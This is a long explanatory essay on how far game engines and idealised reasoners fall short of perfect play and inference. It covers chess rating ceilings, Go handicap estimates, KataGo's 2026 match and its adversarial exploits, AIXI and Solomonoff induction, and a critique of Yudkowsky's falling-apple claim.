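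*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, reports that programmers have done this calculation for every chess position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in databases called tablebases. *How much stronger can AI be?*, a discussion on a Go forum, puts the number of seven-piece positions at 424 trillion and estimates about 38 quadrillion with eight. A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, so tablebases cover only endgames. In Go the board fills up instead of emptying, so the game doesn't become simpler towards the end, and researchers have solved it only on small boards and in some special endgames.

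Nobody knows what perfect play looks like from the opening position of either game, but the best programs clearly haven't reached it. When one of them plays against itself, White wins some games and Black wins others. Between perfect players, either the same colour would win every time or every game would be a draw.

### A ceiling on chess ratings

Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is

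E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 0.09. The best human players have reached ratings a little below 2900.

In notes for a seminar, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan uses this formula to limit how strong any player could be. He calls a way of playing "top-class" if it would score at least 25 per cent against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. Setting E to 0.25 makes 10^(D/400) equal to 3, so

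D = 400 × log10(3) ≈ 191

No player's rating can be more than about 191 points above that of a top-class chess engine. Regan rounds this to 200 and adds it to the rating of Stockfish 17, one of the strongest engines, which puts the ceiling in the 3800s.

The arithmetic is sound, but Regan assumes that Stockfish is top-class. He thinks this is plausible if the engine has plenty of time and varies its moves a little, since an opponent who knew exactly what it would play could steer it towards positions where it makes mistakes. But "every possible opponent" includes opponents that nobody has built, so a good record against existing ones can't prove the assumption.

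Regan also tried to find the rating of perfect play by extrapolation. He used an engine to measure how often players at each rating chose its top-ranked move and how large their average error was. Both measures improve roughly in a straight line as ratings rise, so he extended the lines to a perfect result. The line for matching moves reached 100 per cent at a rating above 5000. In data from the second half of 2024, the line for average error reached zero at 3193, which is lower than Stockfish's own rating. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line to data from January 2025 gave about 3500.

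These estimates disagree largely because of the engine used to evaluate the moves. At Regan's settings, it played at only about 3100 to 3200, so its evaluations of stronger play are partly noise. He warns that any estimate above 3100 from this data needs support from other evidence. Strong engines also agree on the best move only about 75 per cent of the time, so even a perfect player wouldn't always match one engine's choice. Reading the line at 75 per cent agreement instead of 100 gives a rating between 3500 and 4000.

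Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses that the ceiling on chess ratings is near 4000. He believes that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can hold any opponent to one. If he is right about the draw, this explains why ratings have a ceiling, but not where it is.

### A perfect player that wins too few games

Perfect play may not have a single rating. Suppose that chess is a draw, and that a perfect player chooses at random among all the moves that keep the draw. It would never lose, but it might open with an edge pawn as readily as with a strong central move, and it would never prefer positions where its opponent is likely to go wrong. It would win only when the opponent made a losing mistake under little pressure. A fallible engine such as Stockfish looks for positions where it stands better, and human opponents often lose from those.

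In an invented example, a perfect player and an engine each play 100 games against the same chess master. The perfect player wins 40 and draws 60, scoring 70 per cent. The engine wins 98, draws one and loses one, scoring 98.5 per cent. By the Elo formula, the perfect player is rated 147 points above the master and the engine 727 points above. The engine lost a game, which a perfect player can't do, yet its rating is 580 points higher. Regan's bound limits how high a rating can go, but perfect play doesn't guarantee a rating near that limit.

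Letting Stockfish choose among the moves that keep the draw would improve the perfect player. The new player would still be perfect by the definition but would win far more often. How often it won would depend on how well Stockfish's choices matched the weaknesses of its human opponents. The game designer Frank Lantz describes the same effect in poker, where a strategy that no opponent can exploit will win less money from a drunken tourist than one that takes advantage of his mistakes.

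"A perfect player would beat this opponent" is a safe prediction only if the opponent starts from a losing position. From a drawn position, the prediction also requires some knowledge of the mistakes the opponent tends to make.

### Three stones against God

Go players have long discussed perfect play by asking how large a head start a top professional would need against God. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and gets a head start by placing two or more stones before White's first move.

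In an old story of uncertain origin, a top professional said that a handicap of three stones would be enough against God. hyperpape, in *Human level far below the optimum*, repeats the story without naming the professional, and another member of the forum thinks the Japanese player Otake Hideo "allegedly" said it. BobMyers (2005), in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, repeats a version from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, in which most estimates put God three ranks above the best professionals, but one professional would want four stones if his life depended on the game. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* says the usual answer was two stones, and attributes it to Go Seigen and Lee Sedol, two of the greatest players.

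These figures were mostly intuition, but BobMyers tried to calculate one. He supposed that professionals who study a lost game afterwards find a clear win for the loser half the time. A player who found those wins during play would score 75 per cent against an otherwise equal opponent, an advantage he valued at about one and a half stones. He then guessed that God's advantage over professionals is three times as large, or four and a half stones. Another contributor objected that later study finds improvements for both sides, so the supposed wins may disappear when the opponent also plays better. There is also no evidence for the factor of three.

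The largest head start a perfect player could give a professional and still win also depends on how the perfect player chooses among losing moves. With a large enough head start, the professional, playing Black, can force a win. Every move available to White then loses against perfect replies, and the definition of perfect play doesn't determine which one to choose. A perfect player that only tries to lose by as few points as possible would probably overcome a smaller head start than one that knows the professional's habits and sets traps.

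In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in games without a handicap, and professionals discovered how much they had overestimated themselves. Programs kept improving, and The Korea Times reports that before a new match in July 2026, some analysts suggested players might need as many as six handicap stones against the best of them. An official of the Korean Go association gave a lower figure. He said that other professionals could not hold out against the program KataGo with three stones and sometimes lost with four, 박 reports in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*.

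### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The 2026 match tested one of these guesses. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a freely available program that learned mainly by playing itself. Shin started each game with two handicap stones. 류 (2026), in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다”*, quotes him as saying beforehand that, until he was offered the match, he had never won with two stones against a program of similar strength and had never lost with three. He put his chances of winning below 10 per cent if a game turned into a fight, and at 60 to 70 per cent or more if he could reach a quiet endgame.

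Shin Jin-seo lost the first game against KataGo. The program's second move was an approach from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point but made a month of his preparation useless, Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin later started a fight, lost five stones and resigned after 245 moves, when he was an estimated 28.8 points behind.

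In the second game, KataGo entered a long standard opening that Shin had memorised. He played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. By then a quarter of the board was settled, which suited him because it left less room for complications. He then broke his own rule against fighting, cut a large white group in two and won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and the match 2–1.

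The two stones gave Shin a large starting advantage, which reports of the match put at 17 to 18.5 points. The organisers also limited KataGo to 20 seconds a move and made it stop calculating while Shin was thinking, whereas Shin had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo still had four powerful graphics cards.

KataGo's settings may have mattered too. By default, it looks for moves that would work against an equally strong opponent, according to its creator David Wu (writing as lightvector, 2020, in *KataGo new run*). It also has a handicap mode, which assumes a weaker opponent and plays more aggressively to catch up. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and outside commentator, says in an August 2026 interview with Lantz that the organisers turned some of these features down and may turn them back on for a rematch.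 He also says that KataGo's strange move in the first game looked to him like handicap mode.

Shin said he could not yet claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to show that he could. If his chance of winning each game were 50 per cent, he would win at least two out of three half the time. If it were 30 per cent, he would do so 22 per cent of the time. Morse says professionals win roughly 10 per cent of quicker, casual games with two stones against FineArt, another strong program. At that rate, Shin would win at least two out of three only 3 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that Shin did better under these conditions than professionals usually do in casual games, but weak evidence that he was the favourite.

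### What the margin leaves out

It is tempting to use the points to estimate how far Shin is from perfect play. Let B be the total number of points that Black's mistakes cost in a game, and W the total that White's mistakes cost. If Black starts 18.5 points ahead and wins by 11.5, then

18.5 − B + W = 11.5

so B − W = 7. Shin's mistakes cost him seven points more than KataGo's mistakes cost KataGo. He may have lost seven points and KataGo none, or he may have lost 20 and KataGo 13. The match shows only the difference between their mistakes, so it can't show how far either player was from perfection.

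The difference also varied greatly. It was 14 points in the second game and about 47 in the first, if the estimate at Shin's resignation was right. Morse thinks Shin gave up some points on purpose in the third game to keep the position simple. A player who is far ahead can do this and still win, so the seven points don't show that Shin could have kept an even game close.

Comparing KataGo with God, or perfect play, requires an estimate of KataGo's own mistakes. Morse guesses that KataGo is within one stone (about 14 points, by his conversion) of perfect play, because the strongest programs can barely beat one another. If two or three stones separate Shin from KataGo and at most one separates KataGo from God, the old saying would be about right. But programs that learn in similar ways may share mistakes that their games against each other wouldn't reveal.

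People can overestimate how close a program is to perfect play. They had assumed that two leading programs for awari, an African board game, were almost perfect. When researchers solved the whole game in 2002, they could check this, and the programs turned out to have chosen a correct move only 82 and 87 per cent of the time, according to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025).

A program can also be near perfection in points on the board and far from it in rating. In the discussion that hyperpape joined, one member imagines a player rated more than 1,000 points below perfect play whom God still couldn't beat after giving a one-stone handicap. Both could be true because a half-point mistake can decide a game between very strong players. Anyone estimating how close KataGo is to perfect play therefore needs to specify whether they mean points on the board or games won.

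### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published much stronger evidence of hidden mistakes. They trained an opponent to exploit KataGo. According to Husna and Müller, it won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, and more than 97 per cent when KataGo did some search.

Haque and colleagues describe two kinds of attack. One exploited a simple programming fault that made KataGo pass when it was far ahead, even if passing lost the game at once. The other exploited a flaw in what KataGo had learned. The program misjudged the safety of stones that formed a ring, and could fail to detect that its opponent was surrounding them. People could understand this weakness and exploit it themselves.

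KataGo had seemed superhuman because it beat every human who played it normally. Deep Blue's programmers could predict a win from their program's record, but anyone who did the same for KataGo would have been wrong about this opponent. The result also bears on Regan's premise, because a program that loses more than 97 per cent of its games to one opponent can't score 25 per cent against every opponent. KataGo at those settings was therefore not top-class. Stockfish may still be, since it works differently and plays chess, where a player can often survive with a draw. But the Go result shows that a program can dominate all its usual opponents without being top-class.

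KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it had misjudged. Morse says the well-known ring attack no longer works and had nothing to do with Shin's wins. He expects that many other weaknesses remain, and that people could understand them, though less easily than the ring attack. He thinks developers could train those away too once someone found them. This is a reasonable way to improve a program, but success against known attacks can't show that no other attack would work. Only an exhaustive search or a proof could show that, and neither exists for full-size Go.

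### Endgames with known answers

For some Go endgames, researchers can compare a program directly with perfect play. Near the end of a game, the remaining fights may be in separate parts of the board, so a move in one doesn't affect the others. A solver can analyse each fight alone and combine the results mathematically to find the exact best moves for the whole board.

Husna and Müller used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 difficult problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point. KataGo's stronger network, with a short search, found a winning move 73.6 per cent of the time. Husna and Müller also made an easier set of positions by having the solver play out some of the problems. When KataGo played White from these positions against the solver, it won 90.8 per cent of the time, which Haque and colleagues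 report as 109 of 120 games. The solver won all 120 when it played White.

More computation didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits (steps of looking ahead), the stronger network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after a fairly short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. In another, it hadn't found the only winning move after 200,000 visits, and still estimated White's chance of winning at about a third when it was actually 100 per cent. Husna and Müller think that the network hasn't learned the correct relative values of some similar moves, and that it favours simple captures too much.

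Search did better in a comparable test of chess. Haque and colleagues checked Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same ideas as KataGo, against tablebases with up to five pieces. Search removed most but not all of its mistakes. In one position, it needed 12,000 simulated continuations to reject a move that threw away the win. The network dates from 2021, so current versions may make fewer errors.

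Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems are unusually hard for a program because losing half a point turns a win into a loss. In most games half a point doesn't change the result, and it is small compared with the 14 points that Morse gives for a stone. KataGo could therefore fail many of these problems and still be within a stone of perfect play. But the claim that it would play perfectly with more time to think is wrong for these endgames, at least up to 2,000 times the shortest search.

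## AIXI, a reasoner with unlimited computation

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory. It builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1964. A perfect chess player can be defined using the rules of chess, but most real problems come without rules, so an ideal reasoner also has to work out how its surroundings behave. Kripke complained that nobody could say what an endlessly enlarged brain would do. This complaint doesn't apply to AIXI, because a formula fixes its behaviour once someone has chosen a few settings, one of which matters a great deal.

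### A weighted vote among all programs

Solomonoff's predictor reads a string of bits, such as 010101, and gives a probability to each possible next bit. It considers every program for some universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer. A program of n bits gets the weight 2^(−n), which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the total weight behind a string x as

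M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. If x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 or a 1, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose only three programs fit the string 010101. One has 10 bits and continues with 0, while the others have 12 and 13 bits and continue with 1. The predictor gives simpler explanations more weight, so the programs' weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1, and 0 has a probability of 8/11, or about 73 per cent. The predictor discards a program only when the data contradict it, as happens to the two longer programs if the next bit is 0.

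### A finite total of errors

The main theorem applies to any source of bits whose probabilities a program could calculate. The source may be random, like a biased coin. Let μ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let ξ be the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates μ, then

expected total of (ξ − μ)² over all predictions ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

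apart from an added constant that doesn't depend on the source. The expectation is an average over the strings that the source might produce. For K = 1,000, the limit is about 347, however many bits the predictor reads.

The proof works because the true source is one of the hypotheses. Its program has a weight of 2^(−K), so the predictor gives every string at least about 2^(−K) times its true probability. Each poor prediction lowers the ratio of the predictor's probability to the true one, and because that ratio can't fall below about 2^(−K), the predictor can make only a limited number of large errors.

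Because its total squared error stays finite however many predictions it makes, Solomonoff's predictor can't keep being wrong by even one percentage point forever. An error of that size would add 0.0001 to the total each time and pass the limit of 347 after about 3.5 million predictions. Over a billion predictions, the average squared error is at most 347 in a billion, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06 percentage points. The predictor is given no information about the source except that a program could describe it.

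The theorem guarantees much less about the early predictions. No squared error can exceed 1, so the first 346 predictions could all be as wrong as possible without breaking the limit. If the shortest program for the source has a billion bits, the theorem guarantees nothing about the first 346 million predictions. The limit also applies to how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, not to the number of wrong guesses. Given fair coin tosses, the predictor learns to assign heads a probability of 50 per cent but still guesses wrong half the time.

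K also depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short on one may be longer on another. The difference is at most the length of a program that translates between them. A 500-bit translator would raise the limit by about 173, which hardly matters over a billion predictions but could matter a great deal over a hundred. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the claim that Solomonoff's weights are universal with a common view among Bayesians, that learning from data is justified only relative to some prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any data. On this view, no prior is universal.

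### From prediction to action

AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the definition in one line. In cycle k of a life lasting m cycles, AIXI takes the action

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a is an action, o is the observation that follows it and r is a numerical reward. Each q is a program for an environment, and the last sum covers only programs that would respond to the whole series of actions with the whole series of observations and rewards. The sums average over what might happen, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. "Argmax" means the action that gives the highest value.

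For example, AIXI might have two buttons and only two environment programs not yet ruled out. In both programs, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button always gives 0 in the first program and 3 in the second. The first program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight (0.8 against 0.2). With one press remaining, the right button gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so AIXI presses the left button. With ten presses remaining, trying the right button once and then keeping to whichever is better gives 13.2 on average, compared with 10 for always pressing the left. AIXI therefore tries the right button without needing a separate rule for exploration.

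*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI beyond rewards to goals that depend on its whole history, provided that they are continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose a prize grows towards a fixed limit the longer an agent waits, but is worth nothing if the agent never claims it. The agent has no best time to claim the prize, because waiting longer would always make it larger.

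Hutter and Shane Legg also defined a score for intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. This is why it is called the most intelligent agent possible.

### Priors that stop AIXI from learning

In prediction, using a different universal computer adds only a constant to the error limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. In the example with the buttons, suppose the new computer gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which pressing the right button ends all rewards forever. AIXI will then never press it, so it will never discover that the rewards would have continued.

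The proof works for any policy that a program could follow. It uses an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the chosen policy, but never gives any reward again after AIXI first departs from it. Nothing AIXI observes while following the policy is evidence against this environment, so the environment never becomes less probable. If AIXI gives it a probability of about 99 per cent, AIXI will keep following the policy as long as it expects more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward for doing so. If the policy were to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI would do worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right.

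A small change to the computer can stop AIXI from ever taking an exploratory action. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the original computer would have to be only about seven bits longer on the new one, which would raise the limit on prediction errors by less than 3.

AIXI has the highest intelligence score only if the score uses the same computer as AIXI does. With a different one, AIXI can score close to the minimum, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum, which makes AIXI's title of most intelligent agent much less impressive. Hutter had also shown that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter found that this is true of every policy, because for any policy and any rival there is an environment where the policy earns more reward.

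Leike and Hutter know of no satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer. They agree that the ones in their proofs are unnatural, and a reader might object that nobody would choose them. A definition could require short translators to and from a reference computer, but someone would still have to choose the reference. An earlier attempt to average over all universal computers failed because the average it needed doesn't exist.

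The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little. It learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it avoids. Researchers have therefore designed variants that explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one remedy, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while. But Leike and Hutter note that one variant, BayesExp, must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet their formal standard for learning by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because no other action would then do better.

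*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. The paper proves that the agent eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible behaviour, if its initial hypotheses give some weight to the truth. This shows that a universal agent doesn't need an explicit model of the world, but the proof sets no limit on how long the agent might take to get that close.

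### Why no computer can run it

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly. To add up the weights, it would have to determine which programs will ever print the observed data, and no general method can tell a program that will print the data later from one that will run for ever without printing it. A computer can approximate the predictions by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

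Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no procedure is certain to eventually settle on the right action for AIXI in its original form. This corrected Hutter's earlier statement that such a procedure existed. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a computer may never be able to confirm the tie. They avoided this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. They argue that an ideal nobody can even approximate would be useless as a guide to research.

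AIXI can be approximated in principle, but doing so takes an impractical amount of computation. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits. A machine running 10^18 steps a second would need about 80,000 years to run each program for a single step, and every extra bit doubles the time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a version called AIXItl, which limits the programs' length and running time. It is computable but still far too slow to use. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a badly chosen prior can also stop AIXItl from acting at all.

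Hutter reported in 2012 that a more practical approximation of AIXI had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. The program considered a much narrower range of environments than AIXI does, so its success doesn't show how AIXI would behave.

### Legg's limit on computable predictors

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no predictor a computer could run is both as simple to define and as general as Solomonoff's, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

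For any computable predictor, someone can write a program that works out each bit the predictor will predict and prints the opposite. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, where complexity means the length of the shortest program for each. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits.

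Legg also showed that about n bits are enough. The predictor only needs to store the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing for ever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough, then compares their output with the data. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes about 1,020 bits.

A short program can, in principle, learn every sequence of practical interest. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2^n steps, once n is large enough. This covers anything a real computer could produce, and the sequences it leaves out are extremely slow to compute. But the predictor is also far too slow to use. To predict the bit after the hundredth, it would run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in all.

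Legg's theorem therefore refutes the claim that a simple learner could learn any computable pattern with enough computing power. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a simple learner could learn any pattern likely to arise in practice, though it gives no reason to think such a learner would be fast.

### An agent outside its world

Hutter's definition puts AIXI outside the environment it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can alter AIXI's policy. A real system runs on a computer that shares a power supply with other equipment and that people can switch off or modify.

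AIXI can't correct this mistake by learning, because its hypotheses cover only environments that a program could simulate. AIXI isn't computable, so no hypothesis can include an exact copy of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that theories like this require the agent to be larger than its environment, but a real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about.

Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, in which the agent treats its own actions as more data to predict. They considered a simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the agent never learns this rule. But those sequences are chosen to make it fail, and it might never produce them itself. A small adjustment to the probabilities also lets it learn any environment without randomness.

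Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another version, called reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. A computer can approximate it in the long run, which isn't possible with the original. Reflective AIXI removes much of the objection that AIXI can't represent itself. Wyeth and Hutter still consider it seriously limited because it has unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about a system that tries to improve its own program.

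### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed a different ideal that takes the machine's limits into account. They first define a perfectly rational agent by the rule

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

where E is a set of environments with a probability for each, f is any way of responding to observations, and V is the expected score. The definition ignores the time needed to choose a response. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program

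l_opt = argmax_l V(l, M, E)

where l must be a program that the machine M can run. If thinking for longer makes the program lose on time, its score falls.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Searching every line of play to the end would find the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long. The memory holds 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian admit they can't say which.

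For simpler tasks, it is possible to find the best program for a given machine. Suppose a machine that sorts letters has three ways of reading an address, which take two, five and seven seconds and have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter arrives after six seconds, the best program uses the five-second method. On a computer that is twice as fast, the slowest method takes three and a half seconds and becomes the best choice. The best program for one machine can therefore be a poor one for another.

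A claim about the bounded-optimal program for a particular computer is much closer to an engineering claim than one about AIXI. That program's performance on a given task is the best that any software could achieve on that hardware. But for anything as complicated as chess, nobody can calculate this limit, so we can't use it to tell how much an existing program could improve.

### An upper limit for real predictors

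Solomonoff's theory sets one limit that applies to real language models. Suppose the complete program for training a model, without any data, fits into one megabyte, or about 8 million bits. The model predicts each of ten trillion tokens of text before training on it, and its score is its total loss over all the tokens, measured in bits. A result in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) implies that this model can beat Solomonoff's predictor by at most about 8 million bits in total, which is less than a millionth of a bit per token.

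The calculation assumes that the program starts with no other knowledge, and it measures the program's length on the same universal computer that sets the predictor's weights. Under those conditions, no training method of that length could do noticeably better than the ideal on that much text. But researchers can't turn this into a target score, because nobody can compute how well the ideal predictor would do on real text. It could be far better than today's models or only slightly better.

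The limit also doesn't show how much time or money it would take to get close to the ideal, and AIXI's rewards have no comparable guarantee. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in the intelligence score. Someone who claims that an ideal reasoner could learn a particular fact from particular data has to estimate the length of the program needed to describe the data's source, and then show that the data are sufficient. Both requirements apply to the claim that such a reasoner could infer general relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple.

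## Inferring general relativity from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, made the claim about the apple in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, now on the website Read the Sequences. In the story, the stars start to flicker in a code that contains pictures of another universe, sent ten years apart. A civilisation with thousands of Einsteins works out that universe's physics from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even the real Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw.

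Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A Bayesian reasoner revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. He says that Newton's theory might still seem more probable, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

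In Newton's theory, masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter curves space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest path available. The two theories give almost identical predictions for how an apple falls.

### What three frames show

At 30 frames a second, three frames cover two intervals, or a fifteenth of a second. An apple that starts from rest falls

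½gt² = ½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.022 metres

or 2.2 centimetres. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the apple moves about 5 pixels in the first interval and 16 in the second. From these the observer can calculate one acceleration.

At the Earth's surface, relativistic effects are about gR/c² times the size of Newtonian ones, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. This ratio is about 7 × 10^-10, or roughly one part in a billion. A billionth of 2.2 centimetres is less than the width of an atom and about a fifty-millionth of a pixel. Even a perfect camera would help little, because the observer doesn't know g beforehand and so could attribute a slightly faster fall to a slightly heavier planet.

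In Bayesian terms, the odds between the theories after seeing the frames are

P(relativity | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(relativity) / P(Newton)] × [P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton)]

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1 and the data barely change the odds. Solomonoff's prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its program. If relativity's program were 100 bits longer than Newton's, relativity would be about 10^30 times less probable than Newton's theory, both before and after the data. Relativity could be nearly as probable only if the two programs were almost the same length.

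The calculation also shows that "under direct consideration" is ambiguous. Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, so it is already considering general relativity before it sees any frames. On that reading the claim is true, but it would be true without the apple. The frames would matter only if they narrowed an endless list of possible theories to a short one that included relativity.

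### What the apple leaves out

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued against this more ambitious reading. The physicist accepts that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. For example, if the apple turned slightly between frames, its shifting markings would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. But later frames add less and less, and once 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first is nearly redundant. More bits don't guarantee more information either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records only darkness.

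A video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton's law of gravitation, because the apples don't visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

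To explain the apple's fall by attraction between masses, the superintelligence would have to suppose that something about 10^25 times heavier than the apple was just out of view. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Even if the superintelligence thought of attraction between masses, the frames would not show how the force changes with distance.

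Physicists accepted general relativity on evidence from two effects that a webcam pointed at an apple does not record. Einstein's equations accounted for an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), astronomers had known about the shift for decades, so physicists also wanted a new prediction. Astronomers tested one during a 1919 eclipse by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight.

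Defenders of Yudkowsky can reply that he only said the superintelligence would consider relativity. Einstein's equation is short to someone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and a program for it might be about as short as one for Newton's. This is a fair point about the prior. But relativity looked natural to Einstein partly because he was trying to reconcile gravity with his earlier theory of space and time, which he had based on the behaviour of light. Someone who has only seen three frames would not have that theory.

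The image may also contain evidence about light. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend it. A powerful enough mind might infer electromagnetism from this, and then relativity from electromagnetism. However, an ordinary webcam records only three brightness values for each pixel, through red, green and blue filters that the superintelligence knows nothing about. These values aren't enough to reconstruct the spectrum of the light.

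A more promising reply is that the picture's existence is also evidence. Apples need chemistry and cameras need builders, and perhaps few possible laws of physics allow either. Even titotal's two sample images, which were computer graphics made by software with no theory of gravity, came from a world with programmers. The calculation about pixels leaves this evidence out, and including it could rescue a version of the claim. But a reasoner would have to work out which laws lead to camera-builders, and nobody knows how far that would favour relativity. The reasoner would also have to describe the planet, the apple and the camera, which probably takes many more bits than the laws do. A hypothesis with the wrong laws but a simpler account of the scene might therefore need fewer bits overall and be preferred.

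One of titotal's alternatives, that the apple is on an accelerating spaceship, helps Yudkowsky's case. An apple falls the same way on a suitably accelerating spaceship as on Earth, and Einstein built general relativity on this equivalence. A reasoner that considered the spaceship explanation and saw that no video frame could rule it out would have one of the theory's central ideas. But Einstein needed another eight years to get from that idea to his equations.

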